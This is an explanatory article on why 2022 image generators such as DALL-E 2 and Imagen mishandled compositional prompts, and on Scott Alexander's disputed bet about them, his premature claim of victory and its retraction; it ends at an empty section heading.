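# Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on compositional image generation and its disputed resolution

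## Why image models of 2022 struggled to combine objects

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The best known in 2022 were OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen, and Stable Diffusion, and their pictures were approaching the quality of photographs and handmade art. They were far less reliable when a prompt combined several things in a particular way. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that such models would render these prompts correctly by 2025. In September he claimed he had already won, based on images from Imagen, but others disputed the claim. Most of the early evidence about these failures concerns DALL-E 2, because outside researchers could run it, while Google had not released Imagen.

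### What a compositional prompt demands

A prompt is compositional when a picture must combine the objects, attributes and relations as stated to satisfy it. For the prompt "a red ball on a blue box", the picture must show a red ball, a blue box, and the ball on top of the box. A picture can meet some of these requirements and miss others. A blue ball on a red box has the right objects and arrangement but the wrong colours, while a red ball in front of a blue box gets only the arrangement wrong. Matching each property to the object it describes is called attribute binding.

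*CoBind* (2026), which proposes a way to correct binding errors without retraining the model, distinguishes swaps from leaks. If the prompt asks for a red ball and a blue box, a swap produces a blue ball and a red box, while a leak makes both objects red. DALL-E 2 was prone to leaks. An early user who writes as Swimmer963 warned in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that asking for a character with pink hair might fill the whole image with pink objects. The same user found that the model handled one character with a list of traits well but struggled with two characters.

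Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, measured the leakage. They got a golden fish in all twelve images when they asked for "a fish and a gold ingot", but in none when they asked for "a fish and an ingot". Across six such pairs of prompts, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the test images and 15.2% of the controls. They designed the prompts to expose the flaw, so the figures show that leakage happens but not how often it happens with ordinary prompts.

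In all these errors, the picture may still contain everything the prompt mentions. "A red ball on a blue box" and "a blue ball on a red box" use exactly the same words, so a system that registers which words occur, but little about how they relate to each other, will treat the two prompts as nearly the same. DALL-E 2 relied on a component that came close to doing this.

### From prompt to picture in DALL-E 2

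That component is CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that does not generate images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of an image and its own caption to point in nearly the same direction, and pushes those of mismatched images and captions apart. After training, comparing the embeddings of any text and any image gives a measure of how well they match.

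*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how DALL-E 2 reverses this process to turn embeddings into pictures. CLIP's text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding. A second network, the prior, uses the prompt and that embedding to generate an image embedding like one CLIP might produce from a picture that fits the prompt. A third network, the decoder, then generates a picture from the image embedding.

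The decoder is a diffusion model. During training, the developers gradually add noise to real pictures, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the decoder starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps (250 in the paper), guided by the image embedding. Its output is only 64 by 64 pixels, which two more networks enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

Written as probabilities, with y for the caption, z for the CLIP image embedding and x for the finished picture, the whole arrangement is

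P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y).

The right-hand factor is the prior and the left-hand factor is the decoder. The formula doesn't sum over values of z because CLIP assigns each picture exactly one embedding. Errors could arise if the embedding clearly records "red", "blue", "ball" and "box" but only faintly records which color goes with which object. The decoder would then have to get the pairing from somewhere else. It could use the caption, y, which appears in its factor because Ramesh and colleagues also fed the caption to the decoder through a separate text pathway.

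They took that pathway from GLIDE, OpenAI's diffusion model from the year before, which doesn't use the CLIP image embedding. GLIDE's text encoder produces one list of numbers for each piece of the caption, and the image network can use the whole sequence at every attention layer (Nichol, Dhariwal et al., 2021). The paper's selected samples include pictures that combine several things, such as a corgi, a bow tie and a birthday hat, with the colours on the right objects.

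OpenAI routed image generation through CLIP mostly to get more varied pictures. In side-by-side comparisons, human judges found the new model's pictures more diverse than GLIDE's 70.5% of the time, but they thought its pictures matched the caption better 45.3% of the time.

### The red cube on the blue cube

Ramesh and colleagues report in their limitations section that their model is worse than a corresponding GLIDE model at binding attributes to objects. They print samples from both for the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which their model had more trouble with than GLIDE did. The prompt became something of a standard example, though it is an awkward one. Because both objects are cubes, swapping their colours produces the same picture as reversing their positions, so nobody can tell from a blue cube on a red cube which error occurred.

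"Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents", the DALL-E 2 paper, hypothesizes that the model mixed up objects' attributes because the CLIP embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". As evidence, the researchers encoded existing pictures of several objects with CLIP and had the decoder reconstruct them from the embeddings. The reconstructions still contained errors, even though the model had no sentence to interpret. In two of the printed examples the decoder confused the colours of two objects, and in another it did not reliably recover which of two objects was larger. So at least part of the problem did not come from interpreting the prompt. The researchers had kept a separate text pathway in the hope that it would pick up what CLIP missed, but it offered "little help in this regard".

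The paper illustrates this weakness with sample images but reports no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. The model it describes also differs somewhat from the one the public used, which OpenAI trained separately, for longer, on a larger dataset and with a modified architecture.

### Why CLIP could ignore the pairing

A network could train on 400 million captions and still not learn that "red" goes with the noun after it. Most researchers attribute this to the training objective.

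Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It took three times as long to learn to recognise the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a cruder network that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. They then switched to the easier task used to train CLIP, predicting "only which text as a whole is paired with which image", and gained another factor of four in efficiency.

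Suppose a training image shows a red car and a blue dog. CLIP has to match it to its caption in a batch of 32,768. Nearly all the other captions describe something unrelated, so a network can find the right one by checking only for red, blue, car and dog. It would have to match each color to its object only if the batch also contained a caption like "a blue car and a red dog", which is very unlikely.

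Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this reasoning in two ways. First they shuffled the words of the captions in standard tests where a model must match captions to pictures. Most models scored almost as well as before, so a model can do well on these tests while ignoring word order, which the paper calls a "valid shortcut strategy". Then they built a test where the shortcut fails. It shows a model an image and two captions that differ only in which attribute goes with which object, along the lines of "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, another model of the same period, reached 88%, so not every system that links words and images shared this failing.

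The researchers also tested this explanation by trying a remedy. If CLIP ignores pairings because nothing in training penalises it for doing so, then adding swapped captions to the training as wrong answers should help. After further training of this kind, the score on attributes rose from 62% to 71%, and the score on a similar test of relations rose from 63% to 81%. The improvement on attributes was modest, and much of the problem remained.

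How weak was the original incentive? Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, has put a bound on it, for a simplified form of the training in which the network compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time. Let π be the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the right one, and π′ the probability that it happens to contain the same words by chance. Then a network that binds correctly can improve on a version of itself that ignores pairing by at most

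(π + π′) · log 2,

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as unrelated captions become easier to tell apart. On this scale a coin flip between two captions costs log 2, or about 0.69. If one wrong caption in 100,000 has the same words as the right one, the entire reward for learning to bind comes to about 0.000007. CLIP's real training set many wrong captions against each image at once, so the number is only an illustration, but it gives a sense of how little pressure there was.

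A model like CLIP may still be able to bind. Lo proves that embeddings with the required properties exist. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained small models of the same general type from scratch on artificial scenes. Once the training data covered enough of the possible combinations, the models learned to bind, even for combinations that were not in the data.

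Later work has also complicated Ramesh and colleagues' hypothesis. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) confirmed that CLIP does little better than guessing when it has to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, scoring between 50% and 56% on three sets of artificial scenes. But when they trained a simple classifier to identify a particular object's colour from the image embedding alone, it was right about 96% of the time on one of those sets, against 12% for guessing. It was almost always right when using the text embedding. This suggests that the embeddings do contain the pairings of objects and attributes in some form, and that CLIP loses them when it compares text with image.

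This suggests that the fault in DALL-E 2 lies in the prior, which turns text into an image embedding. It fits less well with the muddled reconstructions, which involve no step from text to image. Perhaps a classifier trained for the purpose can detect information that the decoder never learned to use. It may also matter that Ramesh and colleagues trained their own CLIP model for the paper, and that pictures of a few coloured shapes are an easy test. The sources do not settle the question, but either way, DALL-E 2 often failed to bind attributes to objects, and passing through CLIP made it worse at this than GLIDE.

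### Conwell and Ullman's test of relations

The red and blue cubes mostly concern attributes. The other half of the problem is whether the objects stand in the stated relation. Informal trials by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson had already suggested that models struggled with relations, among other things. In the summer of 2022, two Harvard psychologists, Conwell and Ullman, published the first systematic measurement, *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022). They wanted a larger test that did not rely on the experimenters' own opinion of the pictures.

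They chose 15 relations that psychologists and linguists regard as basic. Eight were physical: in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to. Seven involved an agent: pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering. They used six objects (box, cylinder, blanket, bowl, teacup, knife) and six agents (man, woman, child, robot, monkey, iguana). For each relation they drew five pairs at random, with a few restrictions to keep the prompts sensible, such as allowing only a blanket to cover things. This gave 75 short prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", with no colours or other attributes. When OpenAI's content filter refused a prompt, such as "a man kicking a man", they replaced the second party.

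They then took the first 18 images that DALL-E 2 returned for each prompt, 1,350 in all, and recruited 169 people in the United States online to judge them. Each person saw ten prompts, one at a time, each above a grid of its 18 images, and had to click every image that matched. The researchers reminded participants in the instructions that all or none of the images might match. On average, 23 people judged each image.

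Agreement that an image matched its prompt averaged 22.2% (95% confidence interval: 18.3% to 26.6%). It was higher for prompts with agents (28.4%) than for prompts about physical arrangement (16.9%). Every relation scored significantly above zero, but only touching, helping and kicking scored significantly above 25%, and none scored above 50%.

The 22.2% is the average share of people who accepted each image, which is not quite a count of correct images. The average would be about the same if a fifth of the images convinced everyone or if every image convinced a fifth of the judges. The actual results fell between these extremes, and there were many images that no one accepted. Conwell and Ullman suspect that charitable viewing explains some of the higher score for agents. A viewer could accept a picture of one robot touching another as a robot helping a robot, but has less room for interpretation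 when judging whether a teacup is under a cylinder.

Touching had the highest average agreement of the 15 relations, at 42%, but agreement varied widely between prompts. It was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". The high figure shows that the judges would say yes when the picture was right, so they were not simply too strict. Since both prompts use the same relation, the difference must have come from the things being related.

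Conwell and Ullman suggest that familiar pairings account for many of the successes. Photographs of a child and a bowl very often show the child touching the bowl, so a model trained on many of them can produce the right picture without representing "touching" itself. Photographs of monkeys with iguanas are scarce, so the model has no familiar pairing to reproduce. They also note that, outside the 75 prompts, DALL-E 2 easily produced "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon". If it had learned the relations as rules, they argue, it should have been able to apply them to any objects.

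This is an inference from the pattern of results, though I think most readers will find it persuasive. Conwell and Ullman could not check how often children and bowls appear together in the training images, because OpenAI had not published those images. The spoon example also changes both the order of the nouns and the preposition at once. Their comparison with CLIP's own scores doesn't help much either. Across the 75 prompts, CLIP's rating of how well the images fitted the prompt correlated moderately with human agreement (0.39), which they take as evidence that CLIP is at least partly sensitive to relations. But a picture with the monkey missing would score badly with both CLIP and the judges, and that alone could produce a correlation.

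Tests of a later model gave better support for the inference. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave DALL-E 3 much the same prompts, with a third of them reworded. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation the paper compared, but agreement dropped when the prompts reversed familiar scenes, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger".

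## The June 2022 wager, the September claim and the case on each side

The bet grew out of a stained-glass project. In *A Guide to Asking Robots to Design Stained Glass Windows*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described using DALL-E 2 to design windows for twelve virtues of rationality. For scholarship, he wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, founder of the free academic paper archive Sci-Hub, standing in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. None of the pictures put a key in the raven's mouth. DALL-E 2 also drew a library with a window in it instead of rendering the whole picture in the style of stained glass.

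Alexander wrote that a "slightly better language model" would probably fix most of these problems, and he thought they would go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter who goes by Vitor told him this was naive and offered to bet.

They negotiated in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first offered to bet $100 that an AI could make the raven picture before 2025. Vitor was interested but wasn't sure that one picture would test what he saw as the core issue. He proposed requiring success on three out of five prompts, each about as complex as the first, from different domains and with "different ways of stacking concepts on top of each other". Alexander accepted and wrote the prompts.

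### The terms

The test was to take place on 1 June 2025, using the best image model at the time, and Alexander could decide which model was best. The table breaks his five prompts into parts and trims the wording slightly. The full fox prompt was "A 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick".

| Prompt | Style | Main figure and setting | Rest of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
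| Raven | Stained glass | A woman in a library | A raven on her shoulder, with a key in its mouth |
| Cat | Oil painting | A man in a factory | Looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | Digital art | A child riding a llama through a desert | A bell on the llama's tail |
| Fox | 3D render | An astronaut in space | Holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | Pixel art | A farmer in a cathedral | Holding a red basketball |

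The model would generate ten images for each prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. Alexander would win if, on three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog either way. (Surge AI, a company that later judged the images, gave the stake as $3,000, but the parties' own terms have $100.)

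If the two disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide. If Gwern declined, someone called Cassander would decide, and after that they would "figure something else out". If neither bettor could get access to the best model, they would look at the developer's public demonstrations, which Alexander assumed would be rigged. In that case, no money would change hands unless they agreed that one of them was obviously right.

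The rule was therefore lenient about failed attempts but strict about what counted as a success. The prompts were a little easier than what Vitor had first suggested, which was two interacting objects with two relevant properties each. Only one of the five contains a colour, and none requires a model to keep two properties of the same kind apart, as a prompt with a red cube and a blue cube would. Most of the prompts give something to an unusual owner. For example, the cat gets the hat although there is a man in the picture, and the fox gets the lipstick although there is an astronaut. This makes the test harder than it may sound, because Conwell and Ullman's results suggested that DALL-E 2 did best with familiar pairings, and these are all unfamiliar. When Alexander tried the fox prompt on DALL-E 2, some of the pictures had the lipstick on the astronaut.

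The terms didn't cover two issues that later mattered. One, raised by another reader, was whether a picture would count if it followed the grammar in an unintended way, such as by putting the top hat on the man. The other was whether the bet could be won early.

### Why each side expected to win

Alexander gave his reasons in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, dated 7 June 2022 on *Gary Marcus*, a page in an archive of his blog. He relied on the track record of language models and offered no theory of how image models work. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, could not complete sensibly. One prompt described two trophies on a table and then the addition of another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor,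 and counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from a later article Marcus co-wrote, and gave the advanced version a score of four and a half.

He saw a pattern in this. A critic shows that a model fails at some task and argues that the task takes real intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger model of much the same kind does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. Alexander expected the same with image generation, where OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", and it would solve the problems he had run into.

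The scores are weaker evidence than they look. A language model's answers vary between runs, and Marcus had listed those prompts because the old model had failed on them, so it might have got some right on a second try. Alexander also marked the answers himself. But he tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, in case OpenAI had corrected those examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

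Alexander also acknowledged that Marcus could be right that language models lack something important, even if later models fix every failure Marcus lists. His example was ELIZA, an early chatbot that loses track of where it is in a conversation. Someone could build an ELIZA 2.0 without that fault, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

Vitor thought the errors came from a limitation that better versions of the same system would share. He argued that a system needs "an actual internal world model" to get such scenes right, and that DALL-E 2 didn't have one. He saw the same weakness in language models, which he thought did well only when the request left plenty of room for interpretation, as with poetry or fanciful stories. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning that it would take general, human-level intelligence.

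Vitor also pointed to Alexander's track record. Two years earlier, Alexander had suggested that language models would have about 100 trillion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training, by roughly the time of the bet. GPT-3 had 175 billion. Alexander replied that it had been a loose prediction and that models with 10 trillion now existed. Vitor looked into it and answered that those models were not dense networks like GPT, so their parameter counts overstated how impressive they were.

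At even stakes, each man only had to think he was more likely than not to win. Vitor's theory was about "truly solving" the problem, so he could lose the bet and still hold his theory if a model got three scenes right by some easier method.

Marcus was not a party to the bet, but Alexander was arguing with him as much as with Vitor. Marcus uses "compositionality" to mean the way a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and how they fit together. In tweets from April 2022, preserved in *Gary Marcus*, he called it "the wall" and wrote that there would be no artificial general intelligence without it. In *Horse rides astronaut*, an essay from the week after Google announced Imagen, he admitted that DALL-E 2 and Imagen amazed him but thought nearly everyone had misread them. The title refers to DALL-E 2's trouble telling an astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut.

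Alexander and Marcus disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. When they compared estimates that June, Marcus put the chance of reaching general AI without a change of paradigm at 10%, and Alexander put it at 40%. Both therefore thought that something new would probably be needed, but Alexander disputed that the models' current errors showed this. In a follow-up post, he described giving Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody would conclude the child lacked a mental faculty that adults have. She was doing what adults do, only less well, and he thought the same might be true of the models. One child's score is an anecdote, but it illustrates the disagreement. A larger model should make fewer mistakes if they come from a weaker version of the same ability, but if the ability is missing, scale might only hide the gap.

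### What Alexander claimed in September

Alexander announced his win on 12 September 2022 in a post titled *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of it the next day.

The claim depended on Imagen, which encodes its prompts with a large language model instead of CLIP. Alexander had no access to it, so he asked around for someone who did. A reader who worked at Google got permission from their bosses, ran the prompts and sent him ten images for each. Alexander published four of the ten, always including the one he thought best.

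As a safety measure, Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander replaced the humans with robots. In the September post he described this as a demand that was "not-in-the-original-bet". Three years later, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he recalled that he and Vitor had agreed to it. His next account, in *Open Thread 390* from July 2025, supports the earlier version. There he reported Vitor's complaint that he had slightly changed the terms without asking, to deal with the models' limitations, and he accepted it.

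He counted three of Imagen's five prompts as successes.

The cat was the clearest. The picture showed a robot next to a cat, and the cat was wearing the top hat.

For the llama prompt, Imagen drew a robot riding a llama through a desert, with a round object near the llama's rear that Alexander took to be the bell.

Counting the farmer picture as a success required a more generous reading. It showed a robot and a basketball, and Alexander asked readers to agree that the robot was "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", since it was wearing a little hat. He thought having to ask for a robot farmer instead of a farmer had made this prompt harder, and argued that Imagen would otherwise have drawn farmers just as well as it drew robots.

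He conceded the other two. Imagen failed the raven prompt, although it made the whole picture look like stained glass, which DALL-E 2 had not done. It also failed the fox prompt, though Alexander thought it had at least connected the lipstick with the fox.

He had also tried DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Parti, another unreleased Google model. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none of the five prompts right. Parti got two, but produced a correct image for a third only on its eleventh try. Alexander had meant to test Midjourney, a commercial model, but forgot.

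He presented the result as a win. He did not think Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality", but he took the improvement as "some evidence" that larger models and ordinary progress were enough to produce gains. He also pointed out that Google had announced Imagen in May. If he was right about the images, a model that could win the bet had probably existed before he and Vitor made it. One reader had brought up Imagen in the comments under the stained-glass post, as a model that seemed much better at matching adjectives to nouns.

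### The case that he had won

The agreed terms supported Alexander in several ways. He wrote the prompts in June, three months before he published Imagen's attempts, so he could not have chosen them to suit its results. Vitor had accepted the standard of one correct image in ten and had himself proposed using five prompts, though the standard may be low and the test small. The terms also let Alexander pick the model, so the zeros for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion didn't count against him. He kept to the limit of ten images per prompt even though Parti would have had three out of five with one more image for each.

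The test was set for June 2025, and strictly the bet could not be won before then. But if Imagen really had drawn three of the scenes correctly, waiting would have been a formality, because the best model of 2025 would hardly do worse.

Few people disputed the cat image. The llama image was a second success if the round object on the llama was a bell and was attached to the tail. The farmer image then had to be the third, and here Alexander's argument about the robots has some force. Failing the picture for showing no farmer penalizes Imagen on a prompt that Google's own restriction had made more awkward. But the argument depends on what Imagen would have drawn if it had been allowed to draw people, and nobody could check that.

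### The case that he had not

Readers objected that some details in the pictures were wrong. The argument grew so heated that Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI systems, offered a more systematic check. Surge had its professional raters examine the images in several ways.

In the most direct test, Surge AI asked ten raters whether each image accurately represented its prompt. One of the cat pictures satisfied nine of the ten, and two more satisfied seven. The best llama picture satisfied five. Some of the other raters thought the round object was a globe rather than a bell, and some couldn't tell whether it was attached to the llama or the robot was holding it. No one accepted any of the farmer pictures. The raters didn't think any of the robots looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red.

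This greatly weakens the claim about the farmer. Alexander's defence covers only the missing farmer, since the use of robots does not explain a missing cathedral or an orange ball. He had also judged DALL-E 2 more strictly on the same prompt, rejecting its picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral because the farmer was supposed to be inside.

Surge also showed raters the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. For the farmer picture, they described an orange and silver robot against a purple grid, with a basketball hovering above its hand. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. For the llama, one person saw a bell around the animal's neck and another saw one hanging from its snout. The raters had accepted the cat picture when they saw its prompt, but without it they thought the robot and the cat were on a stage or in front of a striped backdrop, and nobody described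 a factory.

This second test is harder to interpret. People leave things out when they describe a picture, so a cathedral that nobody mentions may be there but not obvious. The misplaced bells are stronger evidence, because those raters did report a bell and described it in the wrong place. The test also shows how much it helps to know the prompt. Someone looking for a bell on a tail will find one more easily than someone who isn't, and Alexander had written the prompts.

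The raters seem to have worked from the images on the blog. Surge wondered whether Alexander had sharper copies in which the fox's lipstick was visible, since none of its raters could see any. But he had already conceded the fox prompt, so sharper copies would not have changed his score. He had also published only four images out of ten, but this mattered little because he had included the ones he thought best.

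Surge then had twenty raters compare pictures by DALL-E 2 and Imagen for the same prompts, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen's pictures for the raven, llama and cat prompts, and DALL-E 2's for the fox prompt and, by a slight margin, the farmer prompt. Alexander had counted the farmer as one of three prompts on which Imagen succeeded and DALL-E 2 failed, so the raters' preference makes it hard to see that prompt as an example of progress. It doesn't show that DALL-E 2 passed the prompt, because the raters were comparing sets of pictures and some of them gave credit for things like better pixel art.

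Surge concluded that only the cat clearly met the criteria, that the llama was arguable, and that "the bet should remain on". Even with the llama, Alexander would have been one prompt short. But Surge did not share Vitor's view of the underlying question. It was confident that future models would soon get all five prompts right, and offered Alexander a bet at higher stakes if he wanted to continue.

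Surge AI was stricter about the llama when it returned to the bet about a year and a half later. It summarized the Imagen results by saying that no llama had a bell on its tail, and didn't mention the raters who had thought one did.

### Marcus's objections

In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) conceded that Alexander "may have won his bet" with Vitor but argued that winning it showed almost nothing about compositionality.

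Much of the argument was statistical. Giving a model ten tries at each prompt was "stacking the deck", Marcus wrote, since no schoolchild gets ten tries at an exam question. Five prompts were too few. A fair coin comes up heads five times in a row once in 32 attempts, and someone who repeats the experiment often enough will see it happen. Alexander had also tested several models and made his claim on the one that did best, which increases the risk of mistaking luck for ability. (Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had tested only four.)

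The terms of the bet expressly allowed picking the best model, though this would be a fault in an experiment. The comparison with coins is rather loose, because a coin lands heads half the time by luck, whereas a model that places hats and bells at random would seldom put them in exactly the right places. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had the same ten tries at each prompt and, by Alexander's count, passed none. The repeated tries are a more serious problem, because they allow a model to pass a prompt that it gets wrong nine times out of ten.

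Marcus's deeper worry was about generalisation, since a neural network may succeed on examples close to what it has seen before and fail on ones further away. His example was Minerva, a Google model that could multiply two-digit numbers but failed when both numbers had four digits. Someone who looked only at the small problems might think it understood multiplication. Similarly, Imagen could draw a cat in a top hat without any general ability to work out from a sentence what goes where. Alexander also hadn't tried any prompts that DALL-E 2 could already handle, so he couldn't tell whether Imagen was worse than DALL-E 2 at some things while better at others. Surge's comparison gave this last point some support, since its raters preferred the older model on two of the five prompts.

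Marcus thought Alexander should have used Winoground, which Tristan Thrush, Candace Ross and colleagues had built to test compositional understanding. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The system has to match each caption to its picture. People got about 90% right, and none of the models that Thrush's team tried did much better than chance. By Marcus's count it has 1,600 items, far more than Alexander's test. But it measures whether a system can match captions to existing pictures, so a score on it would not settle whether Imagen could draw the scenes or whether it had drawn a cat in a top hat.

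The rest of the complaint was about Google. Marcus had repeatedly asked the company to give scientists access to Imagen, and Thrush had offered to help test it on Winoground, but neither had received an answer. Marcus accused Google of giving exclusive access to a friendly writer instead. He also guessed that it had privately run Winoground and didn't like the result, though he had no evidence for this. He compared the affair to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. The trainer believed in the horse, and an outside investigator had to discover the real explanation. Marcus was right that nobody outside Google could rerun the prompts.

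### Alexander's reply and retraction

Alexander rejected the accusation against Google. In a reply that Marcus added to the end of his own article, Alexander said the company had "no part in this". He had gone around "begging" for someone to run the prompts, and the employee who agreed had run them exactly as he asked. "Any fault is entirely mine," he wrote. He stressed this because he was grateful that Google would sometimes help an amateur and worried that accusations of deceit would make it less willing.

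Alexander agreed that Marcus had made "useful common sense claims" about how sure anyone should be after five examples. But he stood by his original wording, that the result was some evidence that scale and normal progress were enough. He thought he had been open about how strong that evidence was, and added that the six unpublished images for each prompt would not change much.

Alexander withdrew his claim to have won because of Surge's ratings, not Marcus's statistics. *Edwin Chen*, another page in the blog's archive, preserves the announcement. Alexander wrote that most of the people Chen surveyed thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded, "rather than the 3 I claimed". He added the claim to his public list of mistakes and apologised "to Vitor and others". He guessed that the bet was still on and said he would come back to it in or before 2025.

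Under the terms, any disagreement between Alexander and Vitor was to go to Gwern. None arose in September 2022, because Alexander did not consult Vitor before announcing the win or before retracting it. Vitor raised this when the bet ended, and Alexander apologised in an Astral Codex Ten open thread. He wrote that in his excitement he had lost sight of the fact that he had made "a real bet against a real person".

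## What Imagen's own evidence showed

Google researchers Saharia, Chan and colleagues described Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), four months before Alexander claimed his win. They reported that people preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's, and that enlarging the part of the model that processes the prompt had helped more than enlarging the part that generates the image. Both findings seem to favour Alexander, who expected larger models to fix the errors, though neither came from counting correct pictures.

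### A language model in place of CLIP

DALL-E 2 passes each prompt through a CLIP image embedding, a step that Imagen omits. Imagen processes prompts with the encoder half of T5-XXL, a Google language model; this half has 4.6 billion parameters. T5's developers trained it only on text, about 800 gigabytes of it, by having it repair passages they had corrupted. Saharia and colleagues left the encoder's parameters unchanged while they trained Imagen's image networks on about 860 million captioned pictures.

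The encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, one for each piece of text. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters then generates a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two smaller diffusion models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024. The image network can attend to the whole sequence of embeddings. For "a red ball on a blue box", it can use the embedding for "ball", which T5 computed using the surrounding words, including "red". When the researchers instead condensed the sequence into a single embedding, the results were noticeably worse.

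GLIDE's image network could also attend to the whole caption, so in this respect Imagen is closer to GLIDE than to DALL-E 2. But GLIDE's developers trained its text encoder from scratch on captioned images, whereas Imagen uses the encoder from a large model trained only on text.

Imagen also relies heavily on a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture z twice, once with the prompt c and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

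ε̃(z, c) = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z).

If w is 1, the second term vanishes and the network uses only the estimate it makes with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. This improves the match between picture and prompt, but high values had tended to produce garish, unnatural pictures. Saharia and colleagues traced the problem to pixel values straying outside their permitted range. They rescaled the values at every step, which allowed much stronger guidance. Some of Imagen's advantage may therefore come from a better way of running the model rather than from its size.

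### What DrawBench compared

To compare Imagen with its rivals, the researchers wrote and collected 200 prompts in 11 categories, a set they called DrawBench. Some categories test one skill, such as rendering colours ("A black apple and a green backpack"), counting objects, positioning them or writing text. Others contain rare words, misspellings or long descriptions. One contains prompts that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had used to test DALL-E 2, and another, called "Conflicting", describes unlikely interactions such as "A horse riding an astronaut".

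For each prompt, raters saw eight randomly chosen pictures by one model beside eight by another. They said which set matched the caption better, or that they were indifferent, and then judged picture quality the same way. Each category had 25 raters. They clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for matching the caption in seven of the 11 categories, and for quality in all 11. Imagen's lead was especially large for colours and positions.

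Raters' preference for Imagen is good evidence that it followed prompts better than DALL-E 2, but it doesn't show how often Imagen was right. A careful rater will prefer Imagen if it gets two of its eight pictures right and DALL-E 2 gets none, and also if the scores are eight and seven. Imagen's success rate is 25% in the first case and 100% in the second. A rater may even prefer a set with no correct pictures because it comes closer to the prompt than the other set.

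Saharia and colleagues asked a more direct question about easier prompts, which were captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Raters judged whether each caption accurately described a picture, with "yes" scoring 100, "somewhat" 50 and "no" 0. Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9. Saharia and colleagues did not ask this about DrawBench, where the answers would have been much more informative about the bet.

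The "Conflicting" prompts are probably the closest to Alexander's, which included a fox wearing lipstick and a cat in a top hat. The paper acknowledges that both models struggled with this category, but Imagen often produced some good pictures, for example of "a panda making latte art", and the bet required only one good picture in ten.

Later researchers developed ways to score pictures one at a time. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) breaks a prompt into small yes-or-no questions. For "a blue motorcycle", the first question is whether there is a motorcycle, and the question about its colour applies only if there is. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024), people counted the objects in generated pictures without seeing the prompts. The best of four Imagen versions produced the requested number 34.9% of the time,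 compared with 22.8% for Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. None of Alexander's prompts required counting, and the Imagen versions tested may not include the one he used, but the result shows that a model can beat a rival and still fail most of the time.

### Whether size made the difference

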